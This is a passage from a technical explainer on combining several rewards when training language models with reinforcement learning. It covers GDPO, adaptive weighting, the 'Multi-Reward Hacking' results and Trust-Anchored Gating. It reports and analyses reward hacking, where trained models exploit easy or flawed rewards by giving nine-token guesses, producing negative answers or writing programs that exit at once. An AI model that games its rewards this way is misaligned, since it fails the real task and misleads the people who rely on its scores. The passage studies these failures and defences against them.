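*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also normalises each reward separately, but to solve a different problem. Suppose a model gives two responses, and each can earn one point for correctness and one for format. If the first response earns nothing, GRPO gives the second an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one point or both. GDPO gives it 0.71 for one point and 1.41 for both. GDPO then normalises the summed advantages across the whole batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

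Compared with GRPO, GDPO raised accuracy on AIME competition problems by up to 6.3% for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 2.3% for a larger Qwen model, and it kept more responses within the length limit. Liu and colleagues also found that weighting the rewards works poorly when one is much easier to earn than another, because the model may optimize the easier one even when its weight is lower. They recommend giving the easier reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold.

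Lu and colleagues instead change the influence of the rewards as training proceeds. Their first method keeps the designer's weights but multiplies the total reward by

$$0.5+1.5\tanh(\Delta\mathrm{HV}),$$

where $\Delta\mathrm{HV}$ is the hypervolume that the latest version of the model added. The factor is 0.5 when the model has made no progress on the front, and approaches 2 after a large advance. The results were mixed. With GRPO and balanced weights, accuracy fell slightly from 0.832 to 0.825, while clarity rose from 0.935 to 0.955. In its standard form, GRPO should in fact cancel this factor, because multiplying every reward in a group by the same number doesn't change the normalised advantages.

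The second method computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each reward and increases the weights of rewards whose gradients are large or agree with the others:

$$w_i\leftarrow\frac{w_i\,e^{\tau I_i}}{\sum_kw_k\,e^{\tau I_k}},\qquad I_i=g_i\cdot\sum_kg_k,$$

with $\tau$ controlling the speed of change. Lu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. With GRPO, the method matched the best accuracy of three fixed weightings, 0.836, and reduced the average length from at least 831 tokens to 650. With another training algorithm, RLOO, it reached an accuracy of 0.820, while one of the fixed weightings reached 0.830. The weight on brevity soon fell from a third to about 0.2, mostly in favour of accuracy, which was harder to learn.

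This suits rewards that are all legitimate but differ in difficulty, but it is riskier when some are wrong. If three faulty rewards each have the gradient (1, 0) and one correct reward has (0, 1), the sum is (3, 1). Each faulty reward then gets $I=3$ and the correct one gets $I=1$, so the correct reward steadily loses weight because the faulty ones outnumber it.

### When a second reward ruins the first

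*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, October 2026) showed that adding a reasonable reward to a good one can prevent an agent from learning most of what it would have learned from the good one alone. This can happen even though designers may combine several imperfect rewards in the hope that an agent that exploits one will lose on the rest.

Their theoretical model has a primary reward, such as correctness, and an easier auxiliary reward, such as brevity. Each pays 0 or 1. A policy chooses between two approaches (or a third that earns nothing). The easy approach always earns the auxiliary reward and earns the primary one with probability $c$. The careful approach earns the auxiliary reward with probability $c$ and the primary one with probability $c+(1-c)s$. With $c=0.1$ and $s=0.9$, the averages are:

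| Approach | Primary | Auxiliary | Plain sum | 90% primary, 10% auxiliary |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.19 |
| Careful | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1.01 | 0.83 |

The careful approach is much better for someone who mainly wants correct answers, but the easy approach scores higher on the plain sum of the two rewards. Li and colleagues prove that under GRPO's average updates the policy converges to the easy approach from any starting point. The theorem holds for every rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives a higher score for satisfying one than for satisfying neither, if $c$ and $s$ are below 1.

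On hard prompts, GRPO's normalisation can cancel the reward weights. This can defeat the obvious remedy in this small model, which is to put 90% of the weight on the primary reward. Suppose none of eight responses is correct and four are short. With a weight of 0.1 on brevity, the short responses earn 0.1 and the others 0, which normalise to advantages of +1 and −1. A weight of 0.5 would give the same advantages. So on every prompt the policy can't yet solve, it learns only to be brief.

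Li and colleagues then trained real language models on maths problems. In one setting, the auxiliary reward paid for answers of fewer than 200 tokens. In the other, it paid for negative final answers, which imitates a flaw in a grading program, since only about 5% of the correct answers are negative. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, with four attempts per problem:

| Rewards | pass@4 with brevity | Average tokens | pass@4 with negative answers |
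|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Untrained model | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 |
| Plain sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 |
| 90% correctness, 10% auxiliary | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 |
| Li and colleagues' defence | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 |

With the plain sum, the model learned to give only a nine-token guess. Unequal weights protected this model from the negative-answer flaw but not from the brevity reward. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B eventually gave almost 100% negative answers at every weight tested for such answers, from 0.1 to 0.5.

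MO-GRPO also failed, although it had prevented a similar failure in translation. Once the model has learned to guess, MO-GRPO can't easily recover. Suppose seven responses are short and wrong, and one is long and correct. The long response gets an advantage of +2.65 for correctness and −2.65 for brevity, so the two cancel and the model learns nothing from its one good answer. If the long response is also wrong, its total advantage is −2.65. Li and colleagues didn't include GDPO in the comparison, but it normalises each reward in the same way.

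The pattern was similar for models trained to write programs, with an extra reward for fast ones. With a limit of 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could meet, training on the plain sum of the two rewards led to programs that exited immediately. The pass@4 of Qwen3-1.7B fell to zero, compared with 0.325 for training on correctness alone.

### Making one reward a condition for the others

Li and colleagues' defence, Trust-Anchored Gating, pays auxiliary rewards only when the response also satisfies a chosen anchor reward. With one auxiliary reward and the settings they used, a response earns

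$$R=R_{\text{anchor}}\,\frac{1+R_{\text{aux}}}{2}.$$

The reward is 1 for a short correct answer, 0.5 for a long correct one, and 0 for a wrong one. In the group of eight above, the one correct answer now gets the full +2.65. This reward is close to the conditional reward that Liu and colleagues recommend.

The program chooses the anchor itself, which is new. It trains a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps, then measures each copy's drift from the original as the reverse KL divergence per token. This grows large when the trained copy often writes things that the original would almost never write. The reward that causes the least drift becomes the anchor. In the Qwen maths tests, the auxiliary rewards caused 2.8 to 23 times as much drift as correctness, so the program always chose correctness.

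The defence lowered pass@4 by five percentage points in the brevity setting and made answers 44% shorter than training on correctness alone did. It also produced short, correct answers 33% of the time, compared with 12% for correctness alone and about 21% for the plain sum.

However, low drift can be misleading, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A reward that every response already satisfies gives the model nothing to learn, so it causes no drift and would be elected as the anchor. If the anchor always pays 1, the gate is always open and the remaining rewards add up as before. A designer who already knows which reward matters most should therefore choose the anchor directly.

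These experiments show that summing rewards for different goals doesn't automatically stop a policy from exploiting one of them. The correctness reward was sound, but the policy still favored one that was easier to earn. Summing works only when exploiting one reward lowers the others by more than it raises that one. The experiments don't test several rewards meant to measure the same goal, where there is a stronger case that summing would help.

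### Why shared errors defeat the hedge

Suppose $k$ proxy rewards measure one goal, each with an error of variance 1, and any two errors have correlation $r$. The error of their average has variance

$$r+\frac{1-r}{k}.$$

If eight proxies have independent errors with equal variance, averaging them reduces the error variance to 0.125 times that of a single proxy. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the ratio is 0.56, and adding more proxies cannot bring it below 0.5.

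Methods that look for disagreement can't deal with shared errors either. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains several value functions and collects several ratings of each action. The method gives rewards less influence when the value functions or the ratings disagree, and Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents on small grid tasks. It assumes that the expected error is no larger than some increasing function of the disagreement. Three ratings that are too high by 9, 3 and 3 disagree detectably, but three that are all too high by 5 have the same average error and no disagreement. Li and colleagues make the same point about groups of learned reward models, which share systematic errors and so reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

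Combining independently written rewards could help because different people are likely to make different mistakes. In the boat race, one person might reward entering arrow tiles, another might reward completing laps, and a third might reward distance covered along the track. Circling one tile scores well only under the first reward. Since it scores about the same as proper racing under that reward, adding even a small weight on laps would make racing score higher overall.

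It is hard to make several rewards independent, because people who write them from the same short description of a task may all leave out the same thing, such as avoiding collisions with other boats. Each writer would need different information about the task, or at least a different way of measuring success.

How the rewards are combined matters as much as their independence. If one author's reward has no upper limit, an agent can raise the average of all eight by exploiting that reward alone. Requiring an answer to satisfy all eight would prevent this, but one wrong reward could then block every good answer, as the pessimistic scores did with GX-Chen and colleagues' eight judges. Requiring six of eight would tolerate two bad rewards, provided the other six don't share a flaw.

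There is still little evidence for independent rewards. In the closest of these experiments, by Ichihara and colleagues, an agent chose among 50 options using three noisy measurements of the same underlying value. MO-GRPO found better options sooner than GRPO, which mostly followed the noisiest measurement. But the errors varied randomly from one trial to the next, so they averaged out, whereas a flaw in a written reward increases the agent's reward every time the agent exploits it.

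Designers could also hold back one of the independent rewards and use it to choose between policies, but the choice would still fail if that reward had the same flaw as the others.
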